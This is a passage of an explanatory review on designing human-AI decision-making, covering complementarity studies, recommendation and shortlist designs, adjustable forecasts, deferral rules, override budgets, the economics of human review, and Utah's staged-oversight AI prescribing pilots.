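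Baek and colleagues get around this by comparing whole groups. Suppose that 80% of people would score below 0.5 even if each could take the better of their own result and the model's. If only 20% of the people who worked with the model scored below 0.5, then at least 60% must have done better than either they or the model would have done alone. Using the score where this gap is largest, they estimate that at least 60% of people did so in the first game, 30% in the second and 36% in the third.

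The lower two figures are weaker evidence than they look, because each group had only about 20 people, and chance could easily produce a largest gap of 10 or 20 points between groups that small. Only the first game shows a clear average benefit to individuals (0.048). The average was slightly negative in the second game (−0.012), and the positive average in the third (0.022) could have been due to chance.

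Several features of the experiment probably helped. The person and the language model were almost equally good on their own (0.466 and 0.482), so neither was likely to do much worse by relying on the other. Participants saw what customers had bought after every order, which gave them the feedback that most earlier experiments lacked. They could also change an order by a few units, while a radiologist has to say yes or no. We don't know which of these features mattered. A stronger language model might also have spotted every lost delivery and left people less to add.

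The gain depended on how people took part. When they only gave the language model advice every four periods, the average score was 0.464, which is 0.07 lower than when they made the final decision and slightly lower than the model's score without them.

### Should the pair have to beat both?

Complementarity is a demanding test, but Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that it shouldn't be the only one. It compares a pair only with the person and the AI working alone, so a bad pair can pass. If a person is right 40% of the time, an AI 45% and the pair 50%, the pair has achieved complementarity but is still useless for most purposes. A doctor who always follows an AI that never makes a mistake will give every patient the right diagnosis, yet the pair will fail the test because nobody can improve on the AI.

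The test also depends on knowing the right answers, which people learn only afterwards, if at all. So a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust herself or the AI about the patient in front of her. And because the test uses an average, it can miss a group of patients for whom the pair does worse than the doctor did alone.

Ferrario and colleagues suggest treating past complementarity as one piece of evidence that a patient or regulator can reasonably accept what a person and an AI decide together. Other evidence would include whether the results hold after a software update, whether the people are trained, and whether anyone monitors the errors. This criticism of the test seems only partly right to me, because a company choosing between an AI alone and an AI with a person still needs to know which makes fewer mistakes.

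The person's time matters too. The pair that scores 87.6% gets 2.6 more scans right in every 100 than the AI does. If the doctor spends 10 minutes on each scan, she spends nearly 17 hours on those 100 scans, or more than six hours for each extra right answer. That may be worthwhile for a hospital looking for cancer, but it isn't for a website that recommends films. Ferrario and colleagues call on researchers to look for "efficient" complementarity, in which the gain is worth the effort.

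Counting every mistake equally can also hide a person's contribution. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology and bail decisions, some rare errors are extremely harmful, so it may be worth including people who prevent them even if the AI is more accurate on average. In the pair that scores 83.8%, the doctor corrects 4.5 of the AI's errors in every 100 scans and adds 5.7 of her own, so the AI alone is more accurate. But if the errors she corrects are missed fractures and the ones she adds are false alarms, patients are better off with the pair as long as a missed fracture does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a false alarm.

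## How can an AI suggestion help a person choose without choosing for them?

The doctor who scored 83.8% on the fracture scans had good advice and used it badly. The hospital could train her to use it better, or it could change the advice. Most software recommends whatever would be best if the person followed the advice. But a person may already plan to do the same thing, ignore the recommendation, or follow only part of it. Software that accounts for this can lead to better decisions than more accurate software that doesn't.

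### Advising only where it improves the decision

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, start from what a person would do under each possible recommendation. Suppose a manager is considering an applicant, and the software can recommend hiring him, recommend against it, or make no recommendation. She might hire or reject him in each of the three situations, which gives eight possible patterns. McLaughlin and Spiess sort them into four types of response:

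| Response | Software recommends against | No recommendation | Software recommends hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Her own decision | Her own decision | Her own decision |
| Comply | Rejects | Her own decision | Hires |
| Defy | Hires | Her own decision | Rejects |
| Change | Opposite of her own decision | Her own decision | Opposite of her own decision |

They then assume that nobody defies or changes. A recommendation to hire can turn a rejection into a hire, but never a hire into a rejection. This seems reasonable for most advice, though it could fail if a manager disliked the software enough to do the reverse of whatever it recommended. Under this assumption, only two facts about her matter for each applicant: what she would decide without a recommendation, and whether she would comply with one. A recommendation to hire has an effect only when she would otherwise have rejected the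 applicant and she complies:

$$\text{gain from recommending a hire} = \Pr(\text{she would reject, but complies}) \times \text{average benefit of hiring those applicants}$$

The software may be right about an applicant she was going to hire anyway, but that recommendation is worth nothing.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested this in a hiring game with 1,083 people. Each participant decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants, some good and some bad. Participants knew the role each applicant wanted, while the software had only the applicant's personality type, a letter from A to E. All the engineers were good, compared with 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Someone who used only the role, or only the personality type, could get 76% of the decisions right.

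Five applicants had personality type E, and three of them were good. If the software had to decide alone, it should hire all five, and it would be right about three. But two of the good applicants were engineers, whom a sensible participant would hire whatever the software recommended. The advice therefore mattered only for the other three, and only one of those was good. If the software recommends against type E, and the participant hires the engineers anyway but follows the advice on the other three, she gets four of the five right.

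Participants randomly received no advice or one of four kinds. Predictive advice was the software's best guess about everyone with that personality type. Complementary advice was its best guess about the sales and communications applicants only. Each came in two versions, one of which made no recommendation for two personality types because type alone left the answer unclear.

| Advice | Participants' decisions that were right | Recommendations they departed from |
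|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Predictive, silent on unclear types | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Complementary, silent on unclear types | 80.1% | 28.2% |

Someone who always followed the complementary advice would have got 18 of the 25 applicants right (72%), compared with 19 for the predictive advice. Participants also departed from the complementary advice more often. Yet they did better with it than with the predictive advice, and beat both the unaided participants and the best the software could do alone. A company that judged its software by accuracy, or by how often managers follow it, would have picked the worse design.

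This design needs a lot of information. The researchers knew exactly what participants knew, because they had invented the applicants. A real company has at best a record of the decisions its managers made without advice and how those turned out. McLaughlin and Spiess propose a rule for this case called learning from mistakes. The software recommends hiring a type of applicant if the ones managers used to reject would, on average, have been worth hiring. It recommends against a type if the ones managers used to hire were, on average, not worth it. Otherwise it makes no recommendation. They prove that this can't make decisions worse on average, provided that managers are at least as likely to follow a recommendation when their own choice would have been wrong as when it would have been right, and that the software doesn't make their own choices worse.

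The guarantee makes the rule cautious. In the game, 53% of the type E applicants whom unaided participants rejected were good, so the basic version of the rule would recommend hiring type E. It would give this less useful advice because it doesn't rely on participants to protect the engineers.

It also mattered whether participants understood the software. Of the 961 who got advice, 376 answered at least one question about their software wrongly, and their results were mostly too noisy to show differences between designs. With the complementary advice that was withheld for some types, a perfectly rational participant could in theory have got 24 of 25 right, but people did no better with it than with the simpler version.

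Advice also takes time to consider. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) describes software that takes into account the effort of weighing up advice that contradicts one's own view. The software predicts how likely a person is to accept a recommendation, partly from how confident she is in her own answer, and advises her only if she will probably accept it and the expected gain justifies the effort. It did better than similar software that ignored these factors, but only in tests with simulated people. Staying silent when a person would probably refuse is also dangerous, because the software might not suggest another diagnosis to a doctor who is certain of a wrong one, when she most needs to hear it.

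### Advice that people follow some of the time

Merchants in the 2020 car parts experiment overrode 71% of the stocking tool's recommendations, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) point out in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*. Designers usually calculate recommendations as if people will follow them all. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that when decisions come in sequence, such recommendations can lead to worse results than no advice.

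They demonstrate it with a small abstract example, in which one of the steps could stand for a new treatment that a doctor isn't used to prescribing. Suppose the doctor of the woman with high blood pressure can keep her on the old drug or switch her to a new one, and then has to decide on a follow-up. The new drug is slightly better with the right follow-up, but the doctor's usual follow-up is bad for someone taking it. Using the rewards in the example, and counting each period half as much as the one before, the outcomes are worth:

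- old drug, usual follow-up: 0.50
- new drug, right follow-up: 0.55
- new drug, usual follow-up: −0.45

The best course of action is the new drug with the right follow-up, so software that assumes full compliance recommends both. Now suppose the doctor follows each recommendation with probability θ and otherwise does what she usually does. The expected value is

$$\theta\,[\,0.55\,\theta - 0.45\,(1-\theta)\,] + 0.50\,(1-\theta) = 0.50 + \theta\,(\theta - 0.95)$$

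| Share of recommendations she follows | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.55 |
| 95% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.455 |
| 75% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.275 |
| 0% | 0.50 |

Unless she follows more than 95% of the recommendations, the best advice is to keep the old drug, even though the new drug is the best action. If she follows advice to use the new drug only half the time, the result is much worse than if she never follows it, because she often starts the new treatment and then finishes it in the old way. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any compliance rate between 0% and 100%, there are cases where partly following advice is arbitrarily worse than having no advice.

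Partial compliance can also help. If the doctor's usual follow-up suited the new drug so well that the combination was worth 1.55, following the advice half the time would be worth 0.775, more than either the software's plan (0.55) or her old habits (0.50). This can happen only if the software's plan wasn't the best one available.

A designer who knows the person's usual decisions and the compliance rate can calculate the best advice about as easily as in the ordinary case. The model assumes that she follows each recommendation with the same probability, which real doctors surely don't. But the best advice is the same as long as she follows at least that share of recommendations, even if she departs from the rest in the most damaging way possible.

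In the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, software recommends a box size for each order. Workers often overruled it, sometimes because it didn't account for items that can be folded or squashed. Sun and others, in a study cited by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, found that changing the recommendations workers were likely to overrule reduced overruling by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

This approach is worse for people who would have complied. A careful doctor who would follow the whole plan gets a recommendation for the second-best drug because other doctors are less careful. She may also wrongly conclude that the old drug is better. It would be more honest, and probably more effective, to recommend the new drug and its follow-up as a single package and explain that the drug is dangerous without the follow-up. The calculation is still useful for identifying where a half-followed plan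 does harm.

### A shortlist that leaves the pick to the person

An AI can also offer a set of good options and let the person choose among them. Shoppers seem to like this, since far more of them would let an AI narrow their options than choose for them. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, built a system that narrows options this way and tested it on 1,600 people.

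Participants played a game in which fire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles. At each step they chose one burning tile to put out, and their score was the number of healthy tiles left at the end. An AI trained on the game scored every burning tile according to how useful it would be to put it out. The system then built the set in three steps:

1. Rescale the scores so that the best option gets 1 and the worst gets 0.
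2. Add a very small random amount to every score except the best one.
3. Keep every option whose score is within ε of the best, and block the rest.

If the scores are 1.00, 0.95, 0.91, 0.70 and 0, and ε is 0.1, the player can choose among three tiles (ignoring the random amounts). With ε at 0 she can choose only the AI's favourite, so in effect the AI plays alone. With ε at 1 she can choose any burning tile, so she plays alone. At steps where one tile is clearly best she may have no choice, and when several are nearly equal she has many options. The system probably works because she gets more choice when the AI's scores nearly tie. She then loses little by following her own judgement, and she may notice something that shows which tile is better.

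The right ε depends on the player as well as the AI, so Straitouri and colleagues find it by experiment. The random amounts in step 2 make the average result change smoothly as ε changes. The designer can therefore test the middle of a range, drop the parts that do badly, and divide the rest more finely.

With the best ε, around 0.1, participants lost about 30% fewer tiles to the fire than people playing alone and 2.3% fewer than the AI alone. Human-AI pairs usually do worse than the AI alone when the AI is much better than unaided people, as it was here. These pairs did better because players didn't have to work out when to override the AI. They could depart from the action it rated highest, but not far enough to do much harm.

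The 2.3% lead is small, and some of it may be luck, because the researchers tried dozens of values of ε and reported the best. In principle the best ε can't do worse than the person or the AI alone, because ε = 1 and ε = 0 are both options, but a designer with little data could easily choose the wrong value. All the evidence also comes from a single toy game in which everyone wanted the same thing and the score was known within minutes.

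Blocking also stops a player from using a low-scoring tile when she knows something that makes it the right one. The chief executive with the minister's tip could not act on it if the AI put the doomed country on her list and blocked all the safe ones.

### Letting people adjust the answer

In the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion, people had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) let people change the model's forecasts within limits. In the first study, 288 people predicted real high-school students' percentile scores on a maths test. They learned that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to rely on the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could completely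 overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

A second study, with 816 people, varied how much they could adjust the model's forecasts. Of those who couldn't change them, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2. People seem to want some control, but the amount seems to matter little to them. Those who chose the model and could adjust it moved its forecasts by only half to two-thirds of the limit on average.

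Adjusting a model's forecasts often makes them worse. But people's own forecasts were even worse, so those who could adjust the model's forecasts made smaller errors and earned more in both studies. In a third study, people who had been able to adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied and more likely to believe that the model was better than they were.

Letting people adjust a forecast by at most 2 percentiles gives them almost symbolic control when the forecast is typically wrong by 17.5. This is fine when people use a model less than they should, but it would presumably also lead them to rely too much on a bad model.

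Later work has confirmed that people use a model more when they can adjust its predictions. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people predicted how many bikes a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour. The model's average error was about 80 bikes. Of those who couldn't adjust its predictions, 51% chose to use it, compared with 74% of those who could adjust them by up to 50 bikes. The average error was 128 bikes in the group that couldn't adjust and 110 in the group that could. In a third group, everyone saw the model's prediction and could change it freely, and the average error was 100. People did better when they could adjust the model's predictions, but on average they were still less accurate than the model alone. However, 68 participants were more accurate than the model, and 67 of them had been able to see its predictions.

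Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found that letting people adjust recommendations has a drawback, because their changes made the predictions less accurate. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, did the maths-test task with a recommendation from either the model or another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. They chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the recommendation as given, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. Being able to adjust it also made them more confident in their predictions. But they changed the recommendations with the biggest errors less often, and by less, than those with small errors.

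The studies disagree about accuracy mainly because they compared adjusting with different alternatives. In the two studies where adjusting helped, the alternative was a person's own unaided forecast, which was much worse than the model's. Sele and Chugunova's participants had a decent recommendation either way, so using it more did not improve accuracy, and their adjustments reduced it. Letting people adjust an AI's answer is therefore a good way to get them to use it but not to catch its mistakes.

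People can also have control earlier in the process. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews evidence that forecasters who can choose the model or its settings are more satisfied and make fewer changes afterwards. They are often good at avoiding the worst model, though they don't always pick the best.

### Thinking first, and reasons instead of a verdict

When people see an answer before they have formed their own, they tend to stay near it. In the first maths-test study, participants who saw the model's forecast and could change it freely ended up 8 percentiles away from it on average, compared with 19 for those who made their own forecasts without seeing it. An obvious remedy is to ask for the person's judgement before showing the AI's.

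*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that forced people to think, such as making them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. The forcing designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. However, participants liked these designs less, so choosing a design by user preference could mean rejecting the more effective one.

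Asking people for their own answer first can also lead them to rely too little on the AI. The clinicians in the seven diagnostic tasks answered first, and those who read knee scans then rarely accepted the AI's corrections. In the maths-test study, staying near the model's forecast helped people, because the model was good and this kept them from making very large errors. Asking first therefore makes most sense where the person is at least as good as the AI, or where independent opinions are valuable in themselves. A doctor who writes down her reading before she sees the AI's also creates a record of how often each was right, which a hospital needs to calculate k and c for its own staff.

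Explanations often don't help people tell good advice from bad. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people suggestions from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The suggestions helped, but adding explanations brought no further improvement and made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. People who can't check an explanation may take its presence as a sign of competence.

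Bohlen and colleagues tried a different kind of explanation, showing half their participants charts of how each factor, such as temperature or time of day, affected the model's predictions. Of those who saw the charts, 64% chose the model, against 60% of the others. Their average error was also lower (109 against 116), but neither difference was significant. The charts may still have helped slightly, because the study would have needed nearly 1,300 people to detect an effect that small reliably. Participants saw the charts once, before the task began, and the charts described the model in general, so nobody got the reason to doubt a particular prediction that a person needs in order to override well.

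A more radical change is to leave out the verdict and give the reasons for and against each option. An AI could tell the woman that the new drug lowers blood pressure more than her current one, but that it causes a dry cough in some people and requires a blood test. She can combine this with facts that only she has, like the fact that she sings in a choir. Without a verdict, she has no single answer to stay close to. It also stops her doctor from blaming a recommendation if things go wrong, as Albright thinks judges in Kentucky may have done. But the design gives up the AI's judgement, which was better than the person's own in the hiring and wildfire games. If she weighs the reasons badly, she will get a worse result than if she had taken the advice. The AI can also push her towards an answer by which reasons it lists and in what order.

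### Does a shortlist choose for her?

A system that shows a woman three laptops out of 200 has ruled out the other 197, and she may never know what they were. Someone could fairly object that the system is choosing for her while letting her feel that she chose.

The wildfire game avoids part of the objection because everyone agreed that the aim was to save trees, so the AI could only be wrong about which tile mattered. With laptops, the scores depend on what the buyer wants, and whoever writes the scoring decides how to trade battery life against weight or price. If the seller writes it, the trade-off may include the seller's profit. A narrow ε then makes a disagreement about aims look like a technical fact about which laptops are "best".

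Showing all 200 laptops would still steer her, because they have to appear in some order and few people look past the first page. It is more useful to compare kinds of steering, since some are easier for her to notice and undo. The list could show her how many laptops it left out and why, and let her change the weights or widen the list. The designer could also include a rejected laptop now and then to see whether people choose it, as the random amounts in the wildfire system do on a tiny scale. If people often choose the rejected laptops and stay happy with them, the scoring is wrong.

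These remedies can make the AI's help less effective. In the wildfire game, people did better with the AI's help because they couldn't pick the options it scored badly. If players could have restored the blocked tiles whenever they liked, they would probably have lost some of the 30% improvement. That loss seems acceptable when someone is buying a laptop, because she knows best what she wants, but harder to accept when the options she would restore are dangerous to other people.

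AI can also steer people without removing or recommending anything. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports experiments with 1,305 people based on Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle. Participants could take two boxes or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were already fixed when participants chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. In the first study, 41% left the dollar behind when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, the figures were 42–45% and 15%. The "AI" wasn't actually predicting anything. In another study, 31% of participants gave up the dollar even after five wrong predictions in a row.

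Film recommendations may not work the same way. In the experiment the money depended on the prediction, and some philosophers think that taking one box is the rational choice. On a film service, a wrong prediction doesn't change the film. The influence isn't unique to AI either, since predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than those by AI in stories about job interviews and phone coupons. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with labels such as "you'll love this", which may lead the viewer to act as predicted. A label that describes the film gives her something to judge.

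### A laptop, a film and a treatment

For the laptop, a shortlist that the buyer can adjust seems the best fit. Specifications are easy to score, she can compare three machines in a few minutes, and a mistake rarely costs her more than money. The software lacks facts about her, such as how much she travels and whether she minds a noisy fan. It should ask for these before it scores anything, so that she controls the weights and doesn't have to correct the answer afterwards. If she already knows which laptop she wants and it is a good one, it may be best for the software to suggest nothing.

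Choosing a film needs a different sort of list. The viewer knows her mood tonight, and the software doesn't. The wildfire system would keep the five highest-scoring films, which might all be thrillers if she watched a lot of them last month. Those films would suit much the same mood, so knowing hers wouldn't help her choose. A list with a thriller, a comedy and a slow documentary would have a lower average score, but she would probably choose better from it. Making her write down her own choice first isn't worth the effort when the worst outcome is a dull film. The service can learn how long the list should be from what people choose and finish, although this is an imperfect measure because people also finish films they regret watching.

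For the treatment, the system shouldn't block options that her doctor may have reasons to use. The biggest issue is whether she will keep taking the drug. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite the World Health Organization's finding that long-term adherence to therapy for chronic illnesses is as low as 50%. A drug that works slightly better in trials but needs three doses a day could easily do worse for her than a daily pill. The software could ask which routine she would keep to, then give the case for and against the two or three drugs that suit it.

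The doctor already treats most patients with high blood pressure well, so a software recommendation for every one of them would take up her time and change little. Under the learning-from-mistakes rule, the software would instead advise her on the kinds of patient whose treatment doctors tend to get wrong. To find them, the hospital would have to know how patients would have done on the drug they didn't get. The same gap in the data made the judges' decisions hard to check.

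## Which decisions should go to the AI, to a person or to both?

A doctor who already treats high blood pressure well gains little from software that comments on every patient. A hospital whose software reads scans well may also gain little from having a doctor check every scan, because her time costs money and she will change some correct readings to wrong ones. Most executives in the surveys wanted a person to approve what AI recommends, but whether that improves decisions depends on the case.

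### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an insurer's software accepts or rejects claims, and the insurer can pay someone to review its decisions. Let p be the chance that the software is right about a claim, and L the loss from a wrong decision. Let q be the share of the software's errors that the reviewer fixes, and r the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns.

Without a review, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. With a review, the final decision can still be wrong if the software made an error and she missed it, which has a probability of (1 − p)(1 − q), or if the software was right and she changed the answer, which has a probability of pr. Subtracting the expected loss with a review from the loss without one gives

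$$\text{value of review} = L\,[(1-p)\,q - p\,r]$$

The insurer should pay for a review if it is worth more than it costs. The table is based on three assumptions: a wrong decision costs $1,000, the reviewer corrects 60% of the software's errors, and the reviewer changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones.

| Chance that the software is right | Value of a review |
|---|---|
| 80% | $104 |
| 90% | $42 |
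| 95% | $11 |
| 97% | −$1 |
| 99% | −$14 |

If a review costs $20, the insurer should send the reviewer only claims on which the software has less than about a 93.5% chance of being right. Above about 96.8%, her reviews would do harm even if they were free, because she would introduce more errors than she fixed.

The insurer needs to know p for each claim, not just the average. Suppose the software is right on 98% of 800 simple claims and 80% of 200 complicated ones, an average of 94.4%. At that average a review is worth about $15, so an insurer that knew only the average wouldn't pay $20 for one. Reviewing all 1,000 claims would lose the insurer $5,280, but reviewing only the complicated ones would gain it $16,800. Software can often estimate its own chance of being right, but the estimates have to be calibrated, so that the software is right on about 80% of the claims it gives an 80% chance.

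For the fracture scans, the value of a review depends on the doctor. Per 100 scans, the doctor who scored 87.6% fixed 4.5 of the AI's 15 errors (q = 0.3) and changed 1.9 of its 85 right answers to wrong ones (r = 0.022). If a misread scan costs $1,000, her review is worth $26 a scan. The doctor who scored 83.8% fixed just as many errors but changed 5.7 right answers to wrong ones, so her review loses $12 a scan, even before counting her pay.

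### People who see a confident AI

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, estimated from data which cases to give to people. They used a fact-checking task with nearly 42,000 statements about facts in Wikipedia, 65% of them true. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the economists calibrated these estimates. GPT-4o's best guess was right 73.3% of the time.

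In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 random statements. They saw the AI's probability for each one, could look things up online, and earned 35 cents for each right answer, plus a chance to win $20. The economists then worked out how often people were right at each level of the AI's probability.

When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, its guess was no better than a coin toss, but people were right 62% of the time. When its probability was below 33% or above 69%, so that its guess had more than about a two-in-three chance of being right, people did worse than if they had just followed it. At that threshold, people fixed as many errors as they spoiled right answers, so by the review formula, they were only about twice as likely to fix a wrong guess (q) as to spoil a right one (r). For the insurer's reviewer, q is 30 times r.

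People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a 50% probability. This seems to have done less harm than their overconfidence in their own judgement. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. The economists estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting how people weighed the AI's probability would have added only 0.1. Persuading these participants to trust AI more would therefore have addressed the smaller problem.

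In the second stage, 2,000 other people each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements, in random order. The economists had used the first stage to choose these arrangements and predict their results. The table also shows the AI alone for comparison. Statements that the AI decided count as taking no human time.

| Who decided | Right | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| A person, without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
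| A person who saw the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| A person who saw only a low, middle or high probability | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| The AI alone | 73.3% | 0 |
| The AI when confident, otherwise a person without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| The AI when confident, otherwise a person who saw its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The best policy let the AI decide when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and left the rest to people. Having a person decide every statement lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and took more than twice as long. Showing people the AI's probability on the statements left to them added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Nearly all the gain therefore came from dividing the statements between people and the AI, not from helping people decide. Similarly, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar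 and Salz, 2023) found in the experiment with radiologists that, unless someone can correct people's mistakes in using the AI's predictions, the best design gives each case to a person or to the AI, but rarely to a person with the AI's help.

The best policy would still take people about five and a half hours per 1,000 statements. It would get 16 more right than the AI alone, which is about 21 minutes for each extra right answer. A newspaper might think that worthwhile, but a social network with millions of posts probably wouldn't.

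The participants were lay people checking politically neutral statements, and professional fact-checkers might add more. But AI has improved a lot since the experiment in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026 that got 86.4% of a sample right with web access. The best policy would give people 14% of the statements, compared with 45% under GPT-4o, and would beat the AI alone by about 0.4 percentage points rather than 2.3. If people made every decision, accuracy would fall to 83%. These predictions are based on how the 2024 participants behaved, and nobody has repeated the experiment with the new model. The economists also checked 20 of the new model's apparent errors and found that the database's own answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12, so people may have even less to add than the estimate suggests.

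### Learning whom to ask

Deferral is a rule that sends some cases to the AI and others to a person. The fact-checking policy is a simple version because it depends only on the AI's confidence. In learned deferral, a designer trains the system on past cases, each with the AI's answer, the person's answer and the correct answer, so that it learns where that person tends to be right and the AI wrong. The doctor was right and the AI wrong on 9 of the 100 fracture scans, so a perfect rule would score 94%, compared with 85% for the AI alone. If most of the nine were children's wrists, the system could learn to send the doctor scans of children's wrists even when the AI was confident.

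Designers usually estimate a person's accuracy from cases she judged without the AI, and assume that it won't change when the system chooses her cases. Agarwal and colleagues tested this assumption with the arrangement in which people saw only a low, middle or high probability. Based on data from people who had no help, the predicted accuracy was 61% on the low-probability statements and 74% on the high-probability ones. The actual figures were 73% and 78%, because people used what the AI told them. Their own method, which measures people's accuracy at each level of the AI's probability, predicted 73% and 79%. A system that relies on estimates this far below people's actual accuracy could leave too many cases to the AI.

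A deferral rule can also cut off the evidence needed to check it. If the AI reads every adult wrist scan for a year, the hospital has no record of how the doctor would have read them, so it can't tell whether she would now do better. To find out, it would have to keep sending her a few randomly chosen scans that the rule would otherwise give to the AI.

### Rationing overrides

An organisation can also let people override the AI but limit how often. This seems attractive because managers who often overrode the hiring test made worse hires, and a limit would push them to override it only when they are surest.

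Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how a person should use a fixed number of overrides. They apply their model to homelessness services. In each period, one place in stable housing is free and two households need it. The default rule gives it to the more vulnerable household, but a caseworker can use an override to give it to the other household if that one would benefit more. She should do so only if the extra benefit is at least as large as the value of keeping the override for later.

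Suppose she has one override left and two decisions to make. The default is the best choice half the time, and when it isn't, an override gains 10 months of stable housing. Saving the override for the second decision is worth 5 months on average, so she should use it the first time it would help. Now suppose the gain is 2 months in 80% of the cases where an override would help and 42 months in the other 20%. The average gain is still 10 months, so a saved override is still worth 5. In the first decision, she should therefore use the override only if it would gain 42 months.

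Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of distributions, the best override rate depends on how uneven the gains are, not on their size. If every gain were 10 times as large, a saved override would also be worth 10 times as much, so the person would make the same choices. A low override rate therefore doesn't mean that little is at stake.

In records from St. Louis, caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a type of housing after departures freed up places there. They also made the most overrides on Mondays and early in the financial year. This could mean that the gains from overriding are fairly even, but Pokharel and colleagues caution that staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern. The researchers inferred the default rule from the caseworkers' past decisions, so the data don't show how people ration overrides of an actual AI.

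The model also assumes that the caseworker knows how much each override would help. The less skilled bail judges were poor at spotting risk, so they might have used a quota of overrides on the wrong defendants. A fixed quota can also run out in an emergency. If a flood makes hundreds of families homeless and the software has no data on it, a caseworker may need a year's overrides in a week.

### Checking everything first

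The review rule requires p, q and r, which an organisation doesn't know when it has just installed its software. Early reviews help it estimate them, so they can be worth doing even when the rule wouldn't justify each one on its own. The organisation can then do fewer reviews as it learns how reliable the software is.

Utah is trying this with acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a one-year pilot by the company Nolla Health, which began on October 5. Patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history. The AI then scores the acne and chooses from eight creams, gels and similar treatments. Physicians' oversight loosens in stages:

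1. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out.
2. For the next 400, the AI sends the prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

The company has to qualify for each step. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's alert *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the AI's prescriptions must match the physicians' judgement at least 95% of the time. The AI must also catch every "hard stop", a case in which the patient isn't eligible for the drug and has to go to a physician.

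Acne is a sensible place to start because L is small, as the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Utah had already let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew existing prescriptions, including some for blood pressure. Dinsmore & Shohl's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* (2026) explains that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. The woman with high blood pressure could renew her old drug this way for $4 but would still need a clinician to switch her to the new one.

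A hundred patients are weak evidence about rare mistakes. If the AI misses nothing in 100 cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. Missed hard stops are even harder to rule out, because only patients who have a hard stop can test whether the AI catches it. If 10 patients have one and the AI catches all 10, it could still miss about a quarter of such cases in the long run. Nolla's chief medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That is far more informative if those cases resemble the people who now pay for the app. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) examines how many expert evaluations an organisation needs before it can safely release AI answers without review, and derives a lower bound on the human effort required.

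Agreement with a physician is also an uncertain standard. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that, in early results from the renewal pilot, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's decisions to renew, and agreement rose to 97% after a second physician's review. The AI would meet a 95% standard like the one for acne only after the second review. Agreement may also be too high if physicians see the AI's choice before making their own. Having physicians choose a treatment from the photographs first would be a stronger test.

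### When review becomes a formality

In the fact-checking experiment, people took about 48 seconds to judge a simple statement without the AI's probability. A reviewer who must check 200 insurance claims an hour has 18 seconds for each. That is too little time to find the errors, so q falls towards zero and her review adds almost nothing. Giving her fewer claims, chosen by the review rule, would cost the same and catch more errors.

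She also needs the authority to disagree. If she has to justify every override in writing but can approve a claim with one click, or if her manager asks why she overrides more often than her colleagues, she will probably approve some claims she thinks are wrong. An insurer could ask for written reasons for a random sample of approvals too, so that approving isn't always the easier choice.

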